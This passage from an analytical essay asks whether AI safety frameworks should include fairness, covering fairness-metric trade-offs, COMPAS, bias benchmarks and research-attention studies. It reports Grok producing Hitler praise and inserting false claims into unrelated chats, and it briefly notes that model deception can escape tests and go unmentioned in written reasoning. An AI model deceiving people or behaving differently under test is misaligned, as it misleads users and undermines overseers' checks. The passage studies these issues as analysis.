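This is xAI's own account, and if it is right, the model did not need retraining to praise Hitler. The experiment with demonstrations and documents makes the account plausible, because a chatbot that has to match the tone of an extremist post in effect treats the post as a demonstration.

The MechaHitler problem soon returned for a different reason. Willison (2025) quotes a later statement in which xAI said that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and picked up the meme. xAI changed the prompts again. Earlier, Grok had inserted false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans into unrelated conversations. xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

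xAI lost control of what Grok was saying in public, but this was not loss of control in the sense that frontier safety frameworks use, because Grok did not resist correction and xAI could remove the faulty code. A company that lets a faulty instruction reach the public could also release one that disables a safeguard against cyberattacks. The shared cause would then be the company's release process, and the company could reduce both risks by testing changes to instructions, limiting who can make them, and reversing faulty ones quickly.

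### Do bias scores follow capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety tests measure anything apart from general capability. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results, as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, −100 per cent the reverse order, and 0 no relationship. They treated values below 40 per cent as low.

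| Test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Less stereotyping when the text doesn't give the answer | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Less preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Smaller gaps between groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| ToxiGen | Better recognition of hateful statements | 30.7% |
| Winogender | Fewer mistakes in linking pronouns to people | 75.6% |
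| BBQ, clear questions | More correct answers when the text gives the answer | 76.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Less knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% |

Winogender and the clear BBQ questions largely test reading comprehension, which probably explains why capable models do well on them. Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has nevertheless reported the clear BBQ questions as a safety measure. Scores on the other bias tests and ToxiGen are only weakly related to capability, whereas knowledge useful for weapons grows almost in step with it. Developers who used these bias and toxicity tests could not easily pass off general progress as progress on fairness, which answers one worry behind the dilution objection.

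Capability therefore affects one of these dangers much more than the other. But the weak correlations are imprecise, because with 26 models a correlation below about 39 per cent is hard to distinguish from chance, and many of the models came from the same few developers. A low correlation with capability also doesn't prove that bias has separate causes from other failures, since two kinds of bad behaviour could both be unrelated to capability and still be correlated with each other.

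Correlations from small groups of models can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent trade-off between two safety tests for AI agents, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. Three such tests, none of which measured bias, also ranked the same 18 models differently. Safety is therefore not one property that a single score can capture, even when fairness is left out.

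### Knowing how and being willing

To help someone make a weapon, a model has to know enough and it has to comply. Prejudice has no obvious connection with how much a model knows. A model could know how to make a nerve agent, or know nothing useful about chemistry, whether or not it is biased or abusive.

Compliance with harmful requests has more in common with toxic output, because developers train models to refuse requests for both slurs and weapons advice. Rao and colleagues cite work by Andy Arditi and colleagues in which a single direction in a model's activations controlled refusals. If the same direction governs refusals of both kinds of request, damaging it would make a model both more abusive and more dangerous. Results from Ren and colleagues are compatible with this, though they don't establish a common mechanism. Under one automated jailbreaking method, the correlations between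 capability and resistance were similar, at −34 per cent for harassment requests and −26 per cent for biological and chemical ones.

A model's willingness to help with harm also seems largely separate from its ability to do so. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its tendency to choose safe actions. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of knowing enough to help with a particular weapon and a 10 per cent chance of complying with the request. If the two are independent, the chance of useful help is 0.1 per cent. Better refusal training might halve that. But if the next model has a 50 per cent chance of knowing enough and complies at the same 10 per cent rate, the chance rises fiftyfold, to 5 per cent.

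### What one programme could cover

Abusive language and malicious advice share a cause in at least some models, so even a developer worried only about catastrophes has a reason to monitor toxic output and, better still, the model features behind it. Refusals of slurs and of weapons requests probably also share a cause, although the evidence is less direct. A framework could use insults as a warning sign without treating them as catastrophes.

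Hiring discrimination and deception by a model can both go undetected in tests that use artificial settings and unmentioned in the model's written reasoning, and researchers can reduce both by changing the model's activations. This supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view that people who study either problem should read work on the other. These similarities don't show that fixing one problem will fix the other, and so far nobody has traced an ordinary hiring gap to the toxic persona.

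Discrimination and knowledge of weapons have no known cause or fix in common. Removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology would not change how it ranks accountants, and that knowledge would remain if a developer edited out the internal direction that represents race. To find the résumé screener's two-point gap, a developer would have to measure it directly.

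## Trade-offs among fairness metrics and what they mean for setting a threshold

A developer who wanted to limit the résumé screener's two-point gap would first have to decide which gap to limit. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics, and the same screener can do well on one and badly on another. Some of these conflicts are mathematical, so better engineering cannot always remove them. People who want a narrow framework can therefore go beyond the practical obstacles Fearnley and colleagues describe and argue that fairness must be left out because a release condition needs a threshold and fairness has no single one.

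### Four ways to compare groups

Most fairness metrics apply to tools that flag people. A court might use one to flag defendants who seem likely to reoffend, and an employer might use one to flag applicants who seem likely to do a job well. Four numbers describe how such a tool performs for a group:

- **Base rate (p):** the share of the group that has the outcome, such as reoffending or doing the job well.
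- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags anyway.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines four conditions that compare these results between groups:

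- **Demographic parity**, or statistical parity: the tool flags the same share of each group.
- **Predictive parity:** the PPV is the same in each group.
- **Calibration:** among people with the same risk score, the same share of each group has the outcome.
- **Equal error rates**, or equalised odds: the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in both groups.

A judge wants a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant, which favours predictive parity or calibration. A defendant who will not reoffend cares more about the chance of being wrongly flagged, which favours equal false positive rates.

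The résumé screener's two-point gap is between similarly qualified applicants. If "qualified" means able to do the job well, this is a gap in false negative rates, because the screener rejects 52 per cent of good candidates in one group and 50 per cent in the other. Demographic parity compares all applicants, whatever their qualifications. The employer can check it from its own records if it knows each applicant's group. The false negative rate is harder to calculate, because the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

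### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova showed that the four numbers depend on one another. The proof takes three steps for a group of N people:

1. In the group, pN people have the outcome, and the tool misses a share FNR of them. It therefore makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. A share PPV of all flags are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. The number of wrong flags is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
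3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − p)N people who don't have the outcome.

The N cancels, which leaves

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never wrongly flags anyone.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 70 per cent and a false negative rate of 30 per cent in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50 and 20 per cent.

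| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

If a flag means detention before trial, a harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly detained as one in the second. The operator could equalise the rates at 30 per cent by wrongly flagging 240 people in the second group instead of 60. The PPV for that group would then fall to 140 out of 380, or about 37 per cent, making a flag much weaker evidence that a member is dangerous. The change would also harm 180 more people without helping anyone in the first group.

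If the first group's false positive rate is instead lowered to 7.5 per cent while the PPV stays at 70 per cent, the tool can find only 17.5 per cent of the people in that group who have the outcome, down from 70 per cent. A more accurate tool would reduce the conflict but not remove it. With a PPV of 90 per cent in both groups and the original false negative rate, the false positive rates would be about 8 and 2 per cent.

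A similar result holds for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a tool can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. The first condition is a strict form of calibration, in which, for example, 30 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. The second is that people with the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people without the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

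A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of members with the outcome, and y the average score of members without it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must also be the same, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0).

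Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can nearly satisfy all three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. Both results apply to any method of assigning scores, so an employer could not avoid the conflict by replacing the screener with human recruiters.

### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs followed a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives scores from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. It treats a score of 5 or more as a flag for risk of reoffending.

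| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, later renamed equivant, emphasised that a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Its *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias. Flores and colleagues also found that the scores were well calibrated. ProPublica's own analysis found that overall predictive accuracy was nearly identical, at 62.5 per cent for white defendants and 62.3 per cent for Black defendants.

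Both sides' numbers can be right. Chouldechova pointed out that with base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have some imbalance in its error rates. Her formula implies that if COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black ones, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27 per cent, still far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants. The difference in base rates can therefore account for much of the gap. But it doesn't determine the whole pattern of errors, because the tool also missed a much larger share of white reoffenders.

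The base rates are open to question. ProPublica mostly counted a new arrest as reoffending, but arrests depend on what the police do as well as what the defendant does. If officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the difference in reoffending between the groups, and a perfectly calibrated tool would reproduce that exaggeration. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year datasets, which inflated the base rates and the PPVs but did not change the error rates.

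Equal numbers across racial groups would not have settled whether courts should use COMPAS. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity. People could still object to locking someone up for a crime they might commit later, or to a score that defendants cannot understand or challenge.

### Whether a fair tool has to satisfy the metrics

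If the metrics conflict, either every imperfect tool is unfair in some way or some of the metrics are not requirements of fairness. Brian Hedden defends the second answer in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He examines 11 proposed metrics and argues that a perfectly fair tool can violate all of them except calibration.

The argument uses an imaginary game. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. A tool uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could do better, and the tool ignores which room the person is in. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten people have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as labelled, ten people in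 each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The tool makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair, so their results are harder to predict. Nobody has treated the people in room B unjustly. A tool could satisfy Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions here by giving everyone a score of 0.5, but it would have to discard all the information in the labels.

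Hedden accepts that a violation can still be evidence of unfairness. It might show that a tool relies on race or a proxy for race. The strength of this evidence depends on the people involved, including how many are easy or hard to predict. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues more specifically against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that the label on a coin describes only that coin, while a tool such as COMPAS predicts what one person will do from data about other people. They think this difference matters morally, so a metric that is unnecessary for coins might still be necessary for people. Hertweck (2023), a co-author, explains in a summary that they accept Hedden's reasoning about coins but doubt that it applies to most tools in use.

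Hedden offers a partial answer by also imagining real people sorted at random into two rooms, with a well-calibrated tool predicting, say, whether they will default on loans. The tool now relies on data about other people, and it can still violate the metrics without treating anyone unfairly because of their room. Hedden acknowledges that the example is not closely analogous to cases like COMPAS. A randomly assigned room has no effect on anyone's life, whereas race can affect a person's schooling, job history and arrest record, so a gap between racial groups deserves more suspicion than a gap between rooms.

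Other philosophers keep a role for error rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Babic and Johnson King think a fair decision-maker cares equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal concern. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Hu also questions calibration, because a score that is calibrated for men and women may not be calibrated for every other group to which those people belong, unless the tool is perfect.

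Lazar and Stone's test is useful for a framework because it depends on what the developer could have done. In the coin game, nobody could improve the predictions for room B. But if a screener misjudges one group because the training data contain few members of that group, its developer can collect more data. The same gap would be a reason to act in the screener's case but not in the coin game.

### Approximate fairness and its cost

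The impossibility results concern exact or near-exact equality, but a regulator would normally allow some tolerance. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked for combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that differed between groups by no more than a set amount. With no tolerance, such combinations existed only when base rates were equal, but with a tolerance of five percentage points, there were many as long as base rates were less than 20 points apart. The researchers say that base rates commonly differ by 10 to 15 points in practice.

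They then examined 16 prediction tasks in five real datasets, covering subjects such as exam results, loans and diabetes. For most comparisons, they could find a selection of people that met all three limits without reducing accuracy. Some had no solution, including a Ukrainian language exam on which the base rates were 4 per cent for girls and 11 per cent for boys. The size of the difference between base rates therefore doesn't fully predict whether a solution exists. Solutions were generally easier to find when base rates were close to 50 per cent. Combining characteristics, such as race and sex, tends to make solutions harder to find because the most extreme base rates move further apart.

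Bell and colleagues show that a suitable selection exists, but not that a developer can find it. Their search used the actual outcomes, which a developer doesn't know when choosing. In the worked example above, the original tool would not meet a five-point tolerance, because its false positive rates differ by 22.5 points. A better tool could. If its PPV were 90 per cent in the first group and 85 per cent in the second, with false negative rates of 30 and 25 per cent, the false positive rates would be about 8 and 3 per cent. Whether anyone can build that tool depends on how predictable the outcome is.

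Evidence from working systems is more encouraging, at least for a single metric. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examines four problems in which an organisation could help only a limited number of people or projects. In one, a county in Kansas could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going to jail. The others involved housing inspections in San José, pupils likely to drop out of school in El Salvador, and requests for classroom funding in the United States.

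Rodolfa and colleagues measured recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches, which equals 1 − FNR. In the Kansas programme, the unadjusted models' recall was 40 to 100 per cent higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers then gave each group its own cutoff score, chosen to equalise recall on past data while keeping the total selected at 500. On later data, recall for the two groups was nearly equal. Across all four problems, the share of selected cases that needed help changed by no more than one percentage point.

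The loss of accuracy was small partly because changing a cutoff affects only people near it, whose scores are similar. But Rodolfa and colleagues did not try to equalise every metric at once, and they studied programmes that offer help. A US employer could not copy the method, because US law has barred employers since 1991 from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes in employment tests.

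The proofs also do not rule out every weaker condition. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a relaxed form of calibration that is compatible with equal error rates in nontrivial cases. A regulator would still have to decide whether the relaxed condition preserves what made calibration important.

### Scoring bias in language models

A language model that answers questions has no fixed list of people to flag, so developers often use benchmarks instead. One of the best known is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*), which Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2021 with 58,492 test items based on documented stereotypes. An item might describe an old man and a young man booking a taxi by phone and ask which of them struggled with the app. In the ambiguous version, the text does not reveal the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". The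 clear version adds a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes goes against the stereotype.

The benchmark gives each version an accuracy score and a bias score. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the bias score as based on the share of answers other than "unknown" that match the stereotype. For clear questions, the score is twice that share minus one. For ambiguous questions, the score is that result multiplied by the share of questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 900 of 1,000 ambiguous questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 70 of the other 100. Its score is (2 × 0.7 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4 on a scale from −100 to 100.

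*Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) notes that values near zero indicate low bias. But a model can score zero on ambiguous questions either by always answering "unknown", as it should, or by always guessing and picking the stereotyped person exactly half the time, so developers also need the accuracy score. They need results on clear questions too, because a model that answers "unknown" to everything would look unbiased on the ambiguous ones but be useless. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that two methods reduced bias on ambiguous questions with little loss of accuracy on clear ones, so developers do not always have to trade one for the other.

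Even a perfect BBQ result would reveal little about the résumé screener, because the benchmark rewards a model for declining to guess and a screener has to rank people. Hofmann and colleagues' experiments on dialect also showed that a model can avoid open stereotypes and still make prejudiced decisions.

One of Anthropic's system cards groups BBQ with political even-handedness and election integrity in a section on "bias and integrity". In the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the models performed similarly to earlier ones on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing, or bias and integrity. For the later Mythos 5.1, it called the results across these areas mixed compared with Mythos 5. Readers can't tell from such summaries whether stereotyping rose or fell, so the separate BBQ figures matter more. No BBQ score triggers safeguards under Anthropic's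 Responsible Scaling Policy.

"Bias" in these cards can also mean political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether models treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality. According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 per cent and Llama 4 66 per cent. A threshold for political bias would be separate from one for discrimination, and a model could easily meet one and fail the other.

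### When equal treatment is the wrong target

Anthis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that the usual technical definitions of fairness either do not extend to general-purpose models or are infeasible to apply to them. A court tool makes one kind of prediction about one population, whereas a chatbot writes references, marks essays and summarises medical notes for people all over the world, and what counts as an error differs between these tasks.

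The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and testing each pair on 100 uses takes 4,500 comparisons. Combining race with sex or age would add more. With a conventional statistical test that has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 225 of the 4,500 comparisons would seem to show a difference even if the model treated every group the same. A developer could use a stricter test, but would then miss more of the small gaps that matter at scale.

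Many benchmarks also reward a model for ignoring group differences. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this is sometimes a mistake. The military draft in the United States applies only to men, so a model that gave men and women the same legal answer about it would be wrong. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions in eight scenarios and found that this "difference awareness" is a separate dimension of fairness. Existing methods for reducing bias may reduce it.

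They also separate questions of fact, such as who is subject to the draft, from questions of value, such as which insult is worse. A framework could fairly easily set a required accuracy for questions of fact. For questions of value, someone has to decide the right answer before anyone can calculate a score.

Toxicity filters are meant to limit one harm but can cause another. In a 2019 study, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that people who labelled training data for such filters often rated harmless phrases in African American English as offensive. Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to classify a tweet as offensive if its author was African American. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

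The filter has a higher false positive rate for one dialect. Suppose it wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless messages in standard English and 4 per cent in African American English. If the developer makes the filter stricter and both rates double, the gap grows from two percentage points to four, even though the model's toxicity score improves. A framework that limits toxic output could guard against this by also limiting the false positive rate in each dialect.

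### A threshold for each use

No single fairness metric suits every use, but a particular use may still have a suitable threshold, and a framework can contain more than one limit. The lack of a universal metric is therefore not enough reason to leave fairness out.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest choosing a metric according to what the tool is used for. The false negative rate matters most when a tool allocates help, because the main worry is usually people in need whom it misses, while for a tool that leads to punishment the main worry is people it wrongly flags. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari think, more generally, that people should have the same statistical prospects if they are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. For a job, that feature might be the ability to do it. This principle narrows the choice of metric, but people will still disagree about which features justify unequal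 outcomes. Someone who thinks past discrimination explains part of a difference in qualifications may want demographic parity instead.

US agencies chose a fairness metric and a threshold for hiring in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 per cent of the highest rate for any group. The rule is a loose form of demographic parity. Officials use it to decide which hiring practices to examine, and an employer can still try to justify the gap by showing that the test measures something the job requires. Officials can also treat smaller differences as evidence of adverse impact when they are statistically and practically significant.

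The rule shows that a fairness threshold can be workable, but not that this threshold is a good one for AI. The résumé screener passes easily because its acceptance rate for the disadvantaged group, 48 per cent, is 96 per cent of the other group's 50 per cent. It would still pass if it accepted only 40 per cent of the disadvantaged group, causing 500,000 extra rejections among five million applications. A more selective screener that accepted 0.7 per cent of the disadvantaged group and 1 per cent of the other would fail, although it would cause only 15,000 extra rejections. A framework concerned with widely used models could add a limit on the total number of people affected.

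Choosing a metric for each use suits a company that builds a hiring tool better than the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not know how customers will use it. But the developer can avoid much of the mathematical conflict between metrics by testing the model on résumés that are identical except for the names, as Karvonen and Marks did. Both sets of imaginary applicants then have the same qualifications, so they have equal base rates and the same mix of easy and difficult cases. A difference in that mix causes the trouble in Hedden's coin game. Any consistent gap between the two sets of applicants is therefore due to the changed names.

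A developer could set a limit of, say, three percentage points for such a test. The largest gaps Karvonen and Marks found exceeded that limit, but the gaps stayed within it after the researchers edited the models' activations. The test would not catch a screener that marks down career breaks, which affect more women than men, because matched résumés have the same breaks. Finding that kind of disparate impact still requires data on real applicants.

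### What a limit on gaps can miss

A limit on the size of a gap, unlike a limit on deaths, can be met by treating one group worse instead of treating the other better. The developer of the résumé screener could close its gap by cutting the advantaged group's pass rate from 50 to 48 per cent, which would help nobody in the disadvantaged group unless employers gave them the freed places. In the worked example, equalising the false positive rates added 180 wrong flags. In a talk abstract reproduced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the statistician Sharad Goel argues that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect, and that calibration, though generally desirable, gives little guarantee that decisions are equitable.

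A tool that doesn't work can also have no gap between groups. If it flagged people at random, it would satisfy demographic parity and have equal error rates. Narayanan thinks this is a danger in hiring, where companies advertise that their products have passed bias audits but have not, to Narayanan's knowledge, let outsiders check whether the products predict job performance. Journalists found that one video interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses.

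A framework can address both weaknesses by requiring evidence of accuracy for each group along with a limit on the gap. Narayanan would go further and use fairness metrics only as diagnostics, never as constraints. On that view, a gap above the limit should lead someone to investigate the whole hiring process, and a gap below it should not count as proof of fairness. A frontier safety framework could accommodate this, because a threshold can require an investigation before release instead of automatically stopping the release.

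### The values in catastrophic thresholds

Thresholds for catastrophe also depend on judgements that no theorem can settle. California's law and OpenAI's framework set very different minimum numbers of casualties, and neither number follows from what a catastrophe is. Under Anthropic's policy, someone has to decide how much help with a chemical or biological weapon counts as "significant".

A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons also involves a trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Suppose 100 of every 10 million requests are malicious. If the filter catches 99 of them and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, it blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests, many perhaps from biologists, and only about one in a hundred blocked requests is malicious. A stricter filter would stop more attackers but obstruct more research, so the developer has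 to decide how much obstruction is acceptable. Nobody treats the lack of a single correct threshold as a reason to leave biological weapons out of AI risk frameworks.

The comparison has limits because improving one fairness metric can worsen another, and people disagree about which matters more. By contrast, nearly everyone wants fewer deaths, even if they dispute the number in a law. Narayanan writes that how strongly to correct for unfairness is inevitably a question of values that requires political debate. A company that sets a fairness threshold on its own therefore takes a side in a dispute among the people its product affects, and some of them will object whichever metric it picks.

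## Whether covering both kinds of risk costs attention or political support

Even a workable fairness threshold could weaken a framework's protection against catastrophes. Staff who enforce the threshold might have less time for testing AI systems for weapons risks, and politicians who dislike it might turn against the whole framework. Critics of catastrophe-focused work fear the opposite, that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination. Most of the direct evidence on attention concerns this second fear.

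### Reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate dangers, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading differed in content but not in tone.

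Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on each scale.

| Rating | Scale | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
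| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. In February they also raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harm. The only result that favours the critics is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as May's but does not rule out a small one. The June sample also had no British participants, so it can't show whether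 the May result came from them.

Ratings of this kind don't require trade-offs. A participant can give every harm a 10, but a minister can't spend the same money on two programmes. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage or lobbying. The experiments therefore can't show how extinction warnings affect budgets, staffing or legislators' priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, likewise describes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves questions about funding and regulatory attention open.

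Hoes and Gilardi also tested crowding out in only one direction, whether headlines about extinction reduce concern about immediate dangers. The dilution objection is the reverse, that attention to bias makes people neglect catastrophes. One group read only about immediate dangers, but the article's regressions estimate only the effect of the extinction headlines.

Outside a laboratory, attention to both kinds of harm can grow together, because a single event can increase total attention. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that the release of ChatGPT increased interest in generative AI, which in turn increased worry about extinction. One subject's share of attention can therefore grow without the other receiving less.

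### Two fields that seldom write together

If the same researchers worked on both fairness and safety, time spent on bias would reduce the time they had for catastrophic risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* gives some evidence of how much the two groups overlap. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check each match. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

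The researchers then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that homophily, the share of collaborations that stay within one field, was 83.1 per cent. Their figures imply that it would have been about 51 per cent if the same people had chosen partners without regard to field. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent in networks with the field labels shuffled at random.

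The divide is real, but probably less deep than the headline figure suggests. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 had a mixed record, more than were assigned to either field alone. The published percentages are consistent only if every collaboration counted was between two people who had each been assigned to one field, and it isn't clear how the mixed authors were handled. If the calculation left them out, it omitted the people most likely to connect the fields.

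Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration arises because a few academics write with many others, whatever their subject.

Roytburg and Miller's data do not cover money or staff, but they write that the fields have separate funding streams, conferences and university departments. If that is right, a grant for research on fairness is less likely to come at the expense of a grant for research on catastrophes, though a government could still fund both from one budget. The separation may also create a different problem. Roytburg and Miller think each field gives policymakers an incomplete picture, and they say, as an example, that international reports on AI safety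 have largely neglected bias. That criticism fits the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* better than the 2025 edition they cite.

### Shares and totals

None of this shows whether an organisation with a broad remit neglects severe risks. The studies of American agencies by Biber and Carrigan give a reason to expect this, but they predate AI institutes. A more direct test would compare the British institute's work on dangerous capabilities before and after it dropped bias. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because AI models improved quickly over the same period and the institute had reason to do more testing whatever its remit.

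The size of an institute's budget probably matters more than how the institute divides it. The American government's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). That puts the British budget at about $80 million. If the British institute spent a tenth of its money on bias, it would still have about $72 million for severe risks, more than seven times the American centre's entire budget. A government worried about neglecting catastrophes therefore has more to fear from a loss of political support than from a modest programme on discrimination.

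### What the White House means by bias

Albergotti's source predicted in 2024 that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI" if its advocates grouped it with divisive social subjects. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In the order, Trump called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies built into AI models and "an existential threat to reliable AI". His examples included an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founding fathers.

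In the order, bias means an ideological slant in what a model tells its users. The order's definition of DEI includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many fairness researchers use to explain the gaps they measure. Someone using the order's meaning of bias could therefore regard an adjustment to a model as biased even though a fairness researcher might say it reduces bias.

Suppose a federal agency wants to buy the résumé screener with the two-point gap. The order tells developers not to intentionally encode ideological judgements, so a gap that nobody designed would probably not breach it. Correcting the gap could be riskier. The order also counts "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" as DEI, so an edit that stops a model from using race, like Karvonen and Marks's, seems to comply. Raising one group's scores until the pass rates matched would look more like the "preferred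 outcomes" that Trump condemned.

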